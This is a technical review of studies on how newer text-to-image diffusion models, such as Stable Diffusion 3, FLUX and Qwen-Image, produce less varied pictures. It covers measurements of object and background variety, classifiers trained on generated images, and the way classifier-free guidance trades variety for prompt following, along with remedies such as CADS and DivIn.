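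*GeoDiv* extends the comparison to later models, testing Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Each model generated 250 pictures for every pairing of 10 objects with 16 countries, using prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria", for a total of 160,000 pictures. Language models wrote questions about each object and its background, such as whether a chair has armrests or what kind of road is visible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions for each picture. On a sample of 240 questions, it agreed with the majority of human raters 86% of the time.

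For each question, the variety score is

D = (exp(H) − 1) / (k − 1)

where H is the entropy of the answers and k is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer, and 1 if all the answers are equally common. For a question with two possible answers, a split of 90% to 10% gives a score of about 0.38.

| Source of pictures | Variety of objects | Variety of backgrounds | Overall |
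|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GeoDE photographs | 0.60 | 0.42 | – |

Variety fell with each new version of Stable Diffusion, for both objects and backgrounds. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 drew dogs only with folded ears, and 99% of the Egyptian houses from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were made of stone. Images from all four models nearly always showed food on a round white plate.

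The overall score also includes variation in apparent wealth and in the condition of the objects. FLUX.1-dev has the lowest overall score largely because almost everything it draws looks well kept. Its objects averaged 4.73 for condition on a scale from 1 to 5. The variety of conditions scored 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the GeoDE photographs.

The models ran at their default settings, so differences in guidance may explain part of the decline. The real photographs are also only a rough benchmark, because the set used here included none from India or the United States.

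### Stable Diffusion 3 is less varied than XL

In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making pictures from the same prompt more varied. As a baseline, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3 without the method on 2,000 COCO captions, so the three models can be compared directly.

| Model | Pictures per prompt | Average pairwise similarity | Vendi score | Recall | CLIPScore |
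|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 0.151 | 4.74 | 0.606 | 30.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3 | 0.203 | 2.86 | 0.668 | 31.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 5 | 0.294 | 4.25 | 0.522 | 31.9 |

Average similarity rises from one model to the next, and it is almost twice as high for Stable Diffusion 3 as for version 1.5. XL and Stable Diffusion 3 have nearly the same CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, but the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 are much more alike. This is a second case in which a newer model gives less variety while following prompts about equally well, at least as far as CLIP can measure.

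XL's Vendi score looks very low only because its sets contained three pictures. A fairer comparison estimates each model's score for five pictures from its average similarity, using the formula for sets whose pictures are all equally similar. The estimates are about 4.80 for version 1.5, 4.66 for XL and 4.34 for Stable Diffusion 3, which puts XL between the other two.

Recall doesn't follow the same order, since XL has higher recall than version 1.5. Recall is measured over the whole set of images, so it doesn't have to match the variety within a single prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 has both the lowest recall and the highest similarity.

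The size of these differences is somewhat uncertain because of the guidance settings. Lee and colleagues used the same guidance scale for every method they compared, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but guidance may still have been stronger in some models than in others. The samplers also differed, with 50 steps for version 1.5 and XL and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3. Unlike the Meta comparison, this one tested each model at a single setting, so stronger guidance could account for part of the gap between XL and Stable Diffusion 3.

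The order was at least the same in an earlier set of measurements. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) tested the three unmodified models on COCO captions, with three to five pictures per prompt. The average similarity was 0.166 for version 1.5, 0.217 for XL and 0.303 for Stable Diffusion 3. Recall fell in the same order, from 0.671 to 0.654 to 0.583, so XL's higher recall in the newer measurements is not consistent.

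Both papers, like the one by Harrington and colleagues, adjust the initial noise to restore variety. The method of Lee and colleagues uses the model's first rough estimate of each finished picture. It changes the noise to make the estimates in a set differ as much as possible as a group, while a penalty keeps each estimate close to its original. In Stable Diffusion 3, this lowered the average similarity from 0.294 to 0.254, which is still well above the 0.151 of unadjusted version 1.5.

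The adjustment also slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 3's average score on ImageReward, a model of human preference, from 1.05 to 1.01. The unmodified models differ much more, with scores of 0.11 for version 1.5, 0.78 for XL and 1.05 for Stable Diffusion 3. People are therefore likely to prefer the newer models' pictures, even though the pictures for each prompt are more alike.

### Default styles and the people shown

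A master's thesis from Utrecht, *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, tests whether newer versions default to one visual style. It compares versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5 on five sets of prompts, using three measures of visual similarity. Default styles were weak in the early versions and stronger in the newer ones, especially when the prompt gave little direction. The tendency was particularly strong in XL and similar but sometimes weaker in 3.5, so style did not become more uniform with every release.

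The thesis also examined a large collection of pictures that users had made and shared. In this collection, pictures from XL-based models varied more in style than pictures from models based on 1.5, the opposite of the earlier result. Users write their own prompts and often choose versions that other people have fine-tuned for a particular style, so a strong default style doesn't prevent a community from making varied pictures with a model. But because these pictures come from many prompts and many fine-tuned models, they aren't evidence of what happens when one person changes only the seed.

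The range of people shown doesn't change steadily with each version either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found more gender bias in XL's pictures of people in different occupations than in version 1.5's. Rewording the prompt also changed the mix of people more in more capable models. Testing a model with just one wording could therefore miss much of the variety it can produce, and the researchers recommend at least three to five wordings for each occupation.

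### Prompts that give near-copies in early versions

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* found that early versions produce near-identical pictures for some prompts, which their averages don't show. In the study, a prompt counts as collapsed if its four pictures have an average pairwise similarity above a set threshold, as measured by a network trained to detect copied images. Many of these prompts come from captions in the training data, and the model has memorised the matching pictures.

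The researchers looked at how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 had learned individual training pictures. Pictures linked to collapsed prompts mostly had an unusually low training loss, meaning the model predicted the noise added to them very accurately. The share of collapsed examples with a loss below 0.02 was about 12.5 times the share of normal ones. The collapse also appears early in generation. For a collapsed prompt, the model's estimate of the finished picture is stable and recognisable within the first few steps, while for an ordinary prompt it is still vague.

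Which prompts collapse depends on the model. Prompts that collapsed in Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave much more varied pictures in version 2.1, and vice versa. But four prompts chosen because they collapsed strongly in version 1.4 also collapsed in version 1.5, a further-trained version of the same model.

To test whether differences in training data were necessary for this, the researchers trained four small models with the same pictures, design and training schedule, changing only the random seed for training. To encourage memorisation, they used the same 500 pictures about ten times as often as the rest in all four models. Yet the inputs that collapsed most strongly in one model gave varied pictures in the other three. Chance differences in training can therefore affect which inputs collapse.

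Memorisation is unlikely to explain the general decline in variety since version 1.5, because it affects particular prompts, while the comparisons on COCO average over thousands of ordinary captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also removed duplicate pictures from its training data, which should make memorisation less common, yet the model gave the least varied pictures of the three that Lee and colleagues tested.

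## Thirteen image models from 2022 to 2025, tested as sources of training data

Training a classifier on generated pictures can reveal a lack of variety without any similarity score. A classifier trained on 500 generated pictures of goldfish, each showing one fish from the side in clear water, may fail to recognise a real photograph of a goldfish seen from above, or of several in a murky pond. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen openly available image models released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers only on each model's pictures and testing them on real photographs. With category names as prompts, accuracy was highest for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, and lowest for Qwen-Image, the newest.

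### How missing variety lowers accuracy

Researchers had earlier used this test on GANs. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) pairs it with the reverse test, in which a classifier trained on real photographs is tested on generated ones. This checks whether individual pictures are recognisable. A generator that drew the same perfect goldfish every time would pass the reverse test, but a classifier trained on that one goldfish would do badly on real photographs.

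Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, showed how much variety matters by changing it within a single generator. They trained classifiers on pictures from a GAN called BigGAN-deep instead of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. BigGAN-deep has a setting that trims extreme values from its random input, which makes the pictures cleaner but more alike. At the best setting, the classifier identified 42.65% of real photographs correctly. With the most severe trimming, it identified only 5.11%. Meanwhile, the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that a classifier can identify confidently, rose from 109 to 339.

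More variety does not always raise accuracy, though. With the least trimming, accuracy fell to 40.98%, probably because the extra variety came with more faulty pictures. High accuracy doesn't prove that a generator is good, since one that had memorised the training photographs would do as well as the photographs themselves. Low accuracy shows that the generated pictures differ from real ones in some way that affects how well a classifier learns, which could be a lack of variety or something else.

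### The design of the comparison

Adamkiewicz and colleagues took 200 ImageNet categories, such as goldfish and suspension bridges, with 500 photographs in each. With each image model, they generated a replacement set of the same size, 100,000 pictures per model. Their main classifier was ResNet-50, a standard design, and the test set had 50 real photographs per category. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

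In the main version of the experiment, the prompt was just the category name, so all 500 pictures in a category came from the same prompt and only the random noise could make them differ. The result is therefore closely tied to how much pictures vary from seed to seed.

In the second version, a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, described every real training photograph in two or three sentences. The image model received the category name followed by one of these descriptions.

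The team used a guidance scale of 2.0, a low setting meant to balance quality with variety. Most models ran for 50 steps, and the few-step models ran for four. SDXL made pictures 1,024 pixels wide, and the others made pictures 512 pixels wide. The team shrank all the pictures to 256 pixels before training.

### A decline with exceptions

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy with class-name prompts and omits the three few-step models. Sana and Lumina 2 are open models from 2024 and 2025. The last column shows how well each classifier recognised new pictures from the model that generated its training set.

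| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the model's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
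| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Accuracy on real photographs does not fall steadily from older to newer models, so a model's age is a poor guide to its result. Stable Diffusion 3 gave better training data than the older versions 2.1 and XL, and Lumina 2 beat the older FLUX.1-dev. Within the same generation, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored more than ten points higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The two extremes, however, are the oldest and the newest model.

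With class-name prompts, the models that followed prompts better tended to give worse training data. The team measured prompt following with CLIPScore and with GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colours, positions and counts. The pattern also held for three other classifier designs. But the models differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show that better prompt following makes the training data worse.

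A smaller test at Meta gives some idea how much these figures depend on the set-up. To choose a generator for other experiments, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, prompted four versions of Stable Diffusion with the names of 100 ImageNet categories, made 130,000 pictures with each version, and trained a transformer classifier on each set. Accuracy on real photographs was 59.1% for version 1.4, 59.2% for 1.5, 55.9% for 2.1 and 52.8% for XL. Version 1.5 again beat 2.1 and XL, but it led 2.1 by 3 points instead of 15. Meta used a different classifier and 1,300 pictures per category instead of 500, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

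Adamkiewicz and colleagues also used some of the class-name pictures to train models for two other tasks. SAM3, an automatic labelling tool, marked the objects in both the generated pictures and the real photographs. For object detection (drawing a box around each object), the average precision was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. For segmentation (tracing each object's outline), the average overlap with the correct outline was 75.2%, 49.3% and 12.6% respectively. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev and Lumina 2 fell in between on both tasks. The weakness therefore isn't limited to classification, but these tests aren't an independent check on the pictures because they reused the same ones.

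### Few-step models do worse still

Three of the thirteen models are few-step versions, and the next table compares them with their slower counterparts. Both columns give the accuracy on real photographs of classifiers trained on images generated from class-name prompts.

| Slower model | Accuracy | Few-step model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 30.5% | SDXL-Turbo | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2% | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 15.0% |
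| FLUX.1-dev | 19.3% | FLUX.1 schnell | 16.1% |

Accuracy fell by two-thirds from SDXL to SDXL-Turbo and by almost half from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to its Turbo version. But accuracy on the models' own pictures rose from 83.2% to 99.2% in the first pair and from 77.6% to 97.6% in the second. Both changes would be expected if distillation had made the pictures in each category more alike. The SDXL pair also differed in picture size, so distillation may not account for all of the first drop.

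FLUX.1 schnell was only about three points behind FLUX.1-dev, which was already a poor source of training data and so had less accuracy to lose. Schnell's accuracy on its own pictures was slightly lower, at 94.4%.

### Realistic pictures in an unrealistic collection

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs. It had evidently learned to tell Qwen-Image's goldfish from Qwen-Image's koalas, so a failure of training can't explain the low figure. That task is easy if all the goldfish look much the same. The gap between the two figures was 88 points for Qwen-Image and 34 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

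In the reverse test, a classifier trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures comparatively well, so most of them looked like what they were meant to show.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues explain this by separating the realism of single images from the realism of the whole distribution. An image is realistic if it could pass for a photograph, and a distribution is realistic if its images vary in the ways that photographs do, and about as often. In the team's samples, newer models often placed the object in the centre, in plain view, against a blurred or empty background. One such picture of a goldfish is believable, but five hundred of them lack the variety of real goldfish photographs.

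Density and coverage, the two measures based on neighbouring pictures, measure this distinction. High density with low coverage means that the generated pictures cluster where real photographs are common and leave the rest of the range almost empty. Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed both measures from CLIP features and found this pattern in many of the models that did badly with class names. Across the models, accuracy on real photographs tended to be higher where coverage was higher and density lower.

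Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Sana did not fit the pattern, because their density and coverage were both low. Their pictures were far from the real photographs instead of crowded together among them. For SDXL, this is probably partly because it tends to produce something like an artwork when the prompt doesn't specify a photograph. Such pictures would make poor training data even if the scene changed with every seed.

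This matters most for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The classifier trained on its pictures recognised only 51.6% of new pictures from the same model, the lowest figure of any model, so the pictures can't have formed the neat, uniform groups that Qwen-Image's did. They may have varied a lot, or often failed to show the right object clearly. In the Meta comparison of Pareto fronts, version 2.1 reached the highest recall of the Stable Diffusion versions. Its 15-point drop from version 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of lost variety. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspected that lower variety explained their results for versions 2.1 and XL, but did not measure it.

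### What detailed captions restore

The ranking changed with detailed captions. Qwen-Image, the worst source of training data when prompted with category names, was now among the models that did well, as were FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Coverage rose substantially, most of all for models that had done badly with category names. These models can evidently produce a much wider range of pictures than they do from short prompts. The difference probably has to do with the captions used in their training.

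As Adamkiewicz and colleagues point out, this is a best case. Each caption described a real photograph from the set that the generated pictures were replacing, including its background and often its camera angle. Someone who needed generated pictures because they had no photographs wouldn't have such captions. The test also doesn't show that the seed regained its influence, because most of the new variety came from the prompts.

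One experiment compared 500 pictures made from 500 captions with 500 pictures made from 100 captions, using five seeds for each caption. If a new seed added as much variety as a new caption, the two sets would be equally useful as training data. Reusing captions made more difference for Qwen-Image, FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 than for the models that did well with category names, so changing the seed was a weaker substitute for changing the caption in these three models. This is the study's most direct evidence on seed variance, because both sets had the same number of pictures and used detailed captions.

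A collection can also come closer to real photographs while the pictures for each prompt become more alike. In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) varied how detailed their prompts were, using prompts based on ImageNet and on captioned pictures from the internet. As they added detail, density and coverage generally rose, but the Vendi score for pictures from a single prompt fell. High coverage in a set made from detailed captions therefore doesn't mean that the seed has much effect.

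### Other reasons for the low accuracy

Generated pictures have flaws that would mislead a classifier even if the pictures were as varied as photographs. To locate these flaws, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep the shapes in a scene but remove colour and texture. They trained others to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but hardly any shape. For every image model, the classifiers' shortfall compared with training on real photographs was much smaller with depth maps than with patches. When the researchers filtered the pictures, the shortfall was also much smaller for coarse detail than for fine detail.

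Some of the damage to fine detail comes from the autoencoder, the part that turns latents into pictures. The team passed the real photographs through three autoencoders and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5% with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 69.7% with SDXL's and 70.6% with FLUX's. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, accuracy fell much further, from 51.6% to about 37% with all three. Because the damage is about the same with the old autoencoder and the new one, it can't explain why FLUX.1-dev did so much worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

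The caption results also suggest that bad texture isn't the main reason for Qwen-Image's 9.9%. Prompting with captions made its pictures much more useful for training but hardly improved their texture or fine detail.

Captions may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with variety, by clarifying category names with more than one meaning, such as "nail", "chest" and "crane". In this set, "crane" refers to the machine. If a model always drew the bird, every image in that category would be wrong, and a caption would correct the mistake. But most of the 200 names are clear, so such confusions could account for only a small part of the decline.

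Picture size is a more serious concern. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is designed for 512-pixel pictures, while many newer models are designed for larger ones. A model running below its intended size may crop objects or draw them badly, which would lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the seed. This can't explain the result for SDXL, which ran at 1,024 pixels and still scored 15 points below version 1.5. It could have affected FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, which the experiment didn't test at full size.

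Using a guidance scale of 2.0 for every model raises a similar problem, because the same number affects models differently and people don't normally use each of them at that setting. The low setting may have reduced quality more in some models than in others, though it was not designed to make the newer ones look uniform. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues showed how much the sampling method can matter. When they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards pictures that were hard for the classifier, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.0% with the same generator and the same final number of pictures.

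This objection applies less to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who tried ordinary guidance and three newer methods designed partly to preserve variety. With all of them, and at every prompt length tested on the internet captions, pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were closer overall to the real ones than pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, as measured by a version of the Fréchet distance that uses DINO features. The newer model made more attractive pictures and followed prompts better, but its pictures varied less. This supports the view that lost variety is a large part of the difference between those two models. The study did not include Qwen-Image, so it can't settle the matter for that model.

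*GenSyn10* (2026) imitated CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, using FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and a later version of Qwen-Image at 512 pixels, with settings chosen for each model. Their combined pictures had a recall of only 0.263, meaning that about three-quarters of the real photographs lay outside the range of the generated ones. Model-specific settings evidently don't guarantee good coverage, but the study included no early model for comparison, so it can't show whether coverage has declined.

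*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent models, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A classifier could still separate the copies from the originals with very high confidence. The scenes were taken from the photographs, so differences in the variety of subjects and layouts can't fully explain this result.

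Measuring the two problems separately would help show how much each contributes. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) does this with 50 generated pictures per ImageNet category. A classifier trained on real photographs checks whether each picture is recognisable, and the spread of the pictures' features within a category gives a variety score. If only the variety score were low, that would point to lost variety much more clearly than low accuracy does.

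A newer design can also produce better training data. *DermaFlux* (2026) describes a generator of skin-lesion pictures that uses rectified flow, the method behind FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Classifiers trained on 6,000 of its pictures were consistently more accurate on real lesions than classifiers trained on 6,000 from an older generator based on Stable Diffusion. This shows that rectified flow can produce useful training data, but it doesn't contradict the decline among general models prompted with only a category name, because both generators specialise in skin lesions.

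## Classifier-free guidance: the setting that trades variety for prompt following

The guidance scale is the one setting where raising the value reliably makes pictures from different seeds more alike. Users raise it because it also makes pictures match the prompt better. It controls the strength of classifier-free guidance, a method that nearly all image generators use. But people also ran early versions of Stable Diffusion with strong guidance, so guidance may not explain why newer models vary less.

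### One network, two predictions

A model trained on captioned pictures can generate from a prompt without guidance, but the results tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) describes the reasons as unclear. A GAN can trade variety for quality by narrowing the range of its random input, but the obvious equivalents in diffusion models, such as adding less noise during sampling, produce blurry pictures. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a simple way to make the same trade in diffusion models.

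Their method's only change to training is to replace the caption with an empty one for a random share of pictures, typically 10 to 20%. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), for example, uses an empty string. The network has to predict the noise either way, so it learns to denoise pictures both with and without a caption. Ho and Salimans found that shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, while 50% was worse.

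Each step of generation then works as follows:

1. The network estimates the noise in the latent zₜ with the prompt c. This estimate is ε(zₜ, c).
2. It estimates the noise in the same latent again, with an empty prompt. This estimate is ε(zₜ, ∅).
3. The program combines the two estimates, using the guidance scale w:

ε̂ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · (ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅))

4. The sampler removes some noise, treating ε̂ as the network's estimate.

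At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Above 1, the formula goes past that estimate in the direction in which the prompt changed it. If the estimate for one cell of the grid is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans number the scale one lower, so that zero means no guidance.)

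"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" reports tests of the method on small ImageNet pictures. The FID (lower is better) was 1.80 without guidance, 1.55 at a scale of 1.1 and 26.22 at a scale of 5. The Inception Score (higher is better) rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at a scale of 5. The generated pictures as a set were therefore closest to real photographs with very little guidance, but individual pictures were easiest to recognise with strong guidance.

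### Four compositions at three guidance scales

The formula follows from a simple idea about probabilities. Let p(x|c) be the probability of picture x given the prompt, and p(x) its probability without one. The combined estimate points towards pictures that are likely under a "tilted" density:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

This equals p(x|c) multiplied by (p(x|c) / p(x))^(w−1). The ratio in brackets is large for pictures that the prompt makes much more likely, and increasing w favours those pictures more.

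Suppose a prompt allows four compositions, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose also that all four are equally likely without the prompt. Tilting then means raising each probability to the power w and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The effective number of compositions in the table is the exponential of the entropy of the rescaled probabilities, as in the Vendi score.

| Guidance scale | A | B | C | D | Effective number | Chance that four seeds give the same composition |
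|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 7.5 | 89% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 1.4 | 63% |

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the model can still produce composition D, but a user would need to try tens of thousands of seeds to find it. A user who generates four pictures will usually get composition A in all four.

Guidance favours the compositions whose probability the prompt raises most, which aren't necessarily the most common ones. If the four compositions were each as likely without the prompt as with it, every ratio would be 1 and guidance would leave their probabilities unchanged, however unequal they were.

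### Real samplers depart from the tilted density

Bradley and Nakkiran proved that the usual samplers do not in general draw from the tilted density of clean pictures. The guided estimate is correct for a tilted density at each noise level taken separately. But tilting two densities and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then tilting, so the steps together don't lead to the tilted density of clean pictures.

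They worked out one case exactly, with a single number in place of a picture. The number has a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. Putting guidance scales into their formulas gives these variances:

| Guidance scale | Tilted density | Sampler that adds fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the deterministic sampler's outputs have about one-twentieth the variance of the tilted density. Without guidance, the deterministic and stochastic samplers give the same distribution, so the choice of sampler can affect variety only when guidance is on.

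The error isn't always in this direction. In Bradley and Nakkiran's second case, which has two separate clusters of outcomes, guidance shifted the average. With the deterministic sampler, it also made the distribution lopsided. The four compositions are therefore useful for understanding why guidance reduces variety, but not for predicting how much a given scale will reduce it in a real model.

### The rising price of prompt following

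Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, proved that better prompt following always has a cost of this kind. They define two quantities for any way of choosing pictures:

- **Alignment gain** is the rise in the average of ln(p(x|c) / p(x)), compared with unguided sampling from the prompt.
- **Perception cost** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from unguided sampling. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

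Their theorem shows that no distribution gains more alignment than the tilted density for the same loss of variety. The best possible trade-offs therefore form a curve, and at guidance scale w each further unit of alignment takes away w − 1 units of variety. In the example with four compositions, raising the scale from 1 to 3 gains 0.22 units of alignment and loses 0.18 units of variety. Raising it from 3 to 7.5 gains only another 0.11 and loses another 0.41, so each unit of alignment takes away more than four times as much variety as before.

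Metzer and colleagues also prove that guidance reduces coverage, or how much of the model's range of pictures remains, by the gain plus the cost. In the example, this sum is 0.39 at a scale of 3. The exponential of −0.39 is about 0.68, and the effective number of compositions fell by the same factor, from 3.6 to 2.4.

The theorem covers every sampler and every kind of further training that starts from the same two distributions. But it assumes the network's two predictions are exact, and it measures alignment with the prompt using the model's own probabilities, so it can't guarantee that a person would see a better match.

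The researchers tested whether coverage corresponds to measured variety in DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images of ImageNet categories. They measured variety with Vendi scores computed from DINO features, then compared the rankings by coverage and by Vendi score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Variety of 100 categories before guidance | 0.63 |
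| Variety lost from scale 1 to 1.5, ideal tilted density | 0.79 |
| Variety lost from scale 1 to 1.5, actual sampler | 0.53 |
| Variety lost from scale 1 to 2, actual sampler | 0.46 |
| Order of guidance scales within a category (median of 30) | 1.00 |

The theory therefore ranks guidance scales very well within one category, but predicts only moderately well which categories will lose the most variety. The paper's correlation of 0.97 between predicted and measured Vendi scores across categories and scales is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction includes a minimum level of variety that the researchers fitted separately for each category.

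They also generated pictures with the base version of FLUX.2 klein, at scales from 1 to 13. At a scale of 1, the pictures for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, which they call a recommended scale for this model, the pictures of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. But even at 13, the pictures of houses still had different buildings and framing. Guidance evidently causes much of the sameness in this recent model, though how much depends on the prompt.

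### Guidance for only part of the path

The layout of a picture forms in the first steps of generation, so guidance should reduce variety most there. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* by turning guidance on only in the middle steps. When guidance is off, the sampler still uses the prompt, at a scale of 1.

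In a one-dimensional example with two groups of outcomes, guidance at every step made one group disappear almost completely, because the prediction without the prompt pushed the early steps far outside the range of the data. Switching guidance off at high noise levels brought the group back. With real pictures, strong early guidance drew the results towards what the researchers call a handful of "template images" per prompt.

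"Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models" reports results on ImageNet with EDM2, a model that generates images from category names. Using guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps lowered the model's best FID from 1.81 to 1.40 (lower is better). In a comparison using DINO features, the improvement came mainly from higher recall, which measures variety, with little change in precision. The best guidance scale also rose from 1.2 to 2.0.

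The evidence for SDXL is only visual. The researchers applied guidance at half of the steps with a very high scale of 16, and chose these settings by eye. The sample pictures kept much of their variety in composition and were still crisp. Leaving guidance off for too long produced needlessly complicated and confused scenes.

Another remedy leaves guidance on but blurs the prompt at the start. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, add random noise to the encoded prompt y:

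ŷ = √γ · y + s · √(1 − γ) · n

Here n is fresh Gaussian noise and s sets its strength. At first γ is 0, so the network receives pure noise instead of the prompt. Then γ rises to 1, so the last steps use the true prompt. The early layout therefore depends less on the prompt, but the later steps still make the picture follow it.

With Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 9, CADS raised the Vendi score from 4.80 to 6.41 and recall from 0.25 to 0.37. Precision fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63. Sadat and colleagues also tried lowering the guidance scale in the early steps, which helped less than CADS.

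In their experiments, guidance can't fully explain one model's lack of variety. The model, trained on about 10,000 fashion photographs to draw a person in a given pose, had a Vendi score of only 1.04 at a guidance scale of 4. Its pictures varied little even at low scales, which the researchers attributed to the small training set.

### Choosing the initial noise by guidance

Both remedies change the steps of generation. DivIn, which Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, introduced in June 2026, changes only the initial noise. For a given noise array x and prompt c, the network estimates the finished picture in one step, once with the prompt and once without. The distance between the two estimates is the "guidance potential":

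U(x, c) = ‖x̂₀(x, c) − x̂₀(x, ∅)‖

When a noise array has a high potential, the prompt steers the picture strongly from the first step. The researchers expected such arrays to lead to a few dominant pictures. Across 1,000 prompts with ten noise arrays each, prompts with a higher average potential did tend to give less varied pictures, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Because this correlation compares different prompts, part of it could come from some prompts being more specific than others.

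DivIn then adjusts the noise before generation begins:

x ← x − η · (τ∇U + x) + √(2η) · ξ

The term τ∇U moves the noise towards a lower potential. The second x in the formula keeps the values from growing too large, and the fresh random noise ξ stops different seeds from settling in the same place. η controls the size of the step, and τ controls the strength of the push towards lower potential. One update is usually enough, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it added about 3% to the time per picture.

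In the main test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ImageNet category names as prompts, DivIn raised the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69 and recall from 0.503 to 0.569. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 500 general prompts, it raised the Vendi score only from 1.80 to 1.86.

The two models' starting scores, 4.27 and 1.80, aren't comparable, so the large gap between them doesn't measure a loss of variety. The first score comes from ten pictures per prompt and the second from four, and the prompts were different. The paper's appendix also reports a test of version 1.4 on the general prompts, which allows a fairer comparison.

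| Method | SD 1.4: Vendi score | SD 1.4: CLIPScore | SD 3.5 Medium: Vendi score | SD 3.5 Medium: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.51 | 32.3 | 1.80 | 34.0 |
| DivIn | 2.59 | 31.9 | 1.86 | 34.0 |
| CADS | 2.53 | 32.1 | 1.88 | 34.0 |
| Guidance in an interval | 2.63 | 31.9 | 1.96 | 33.9 |
| Interval and DivIn together | 2.65 | 31.7 | 1.97 | 34.0 |

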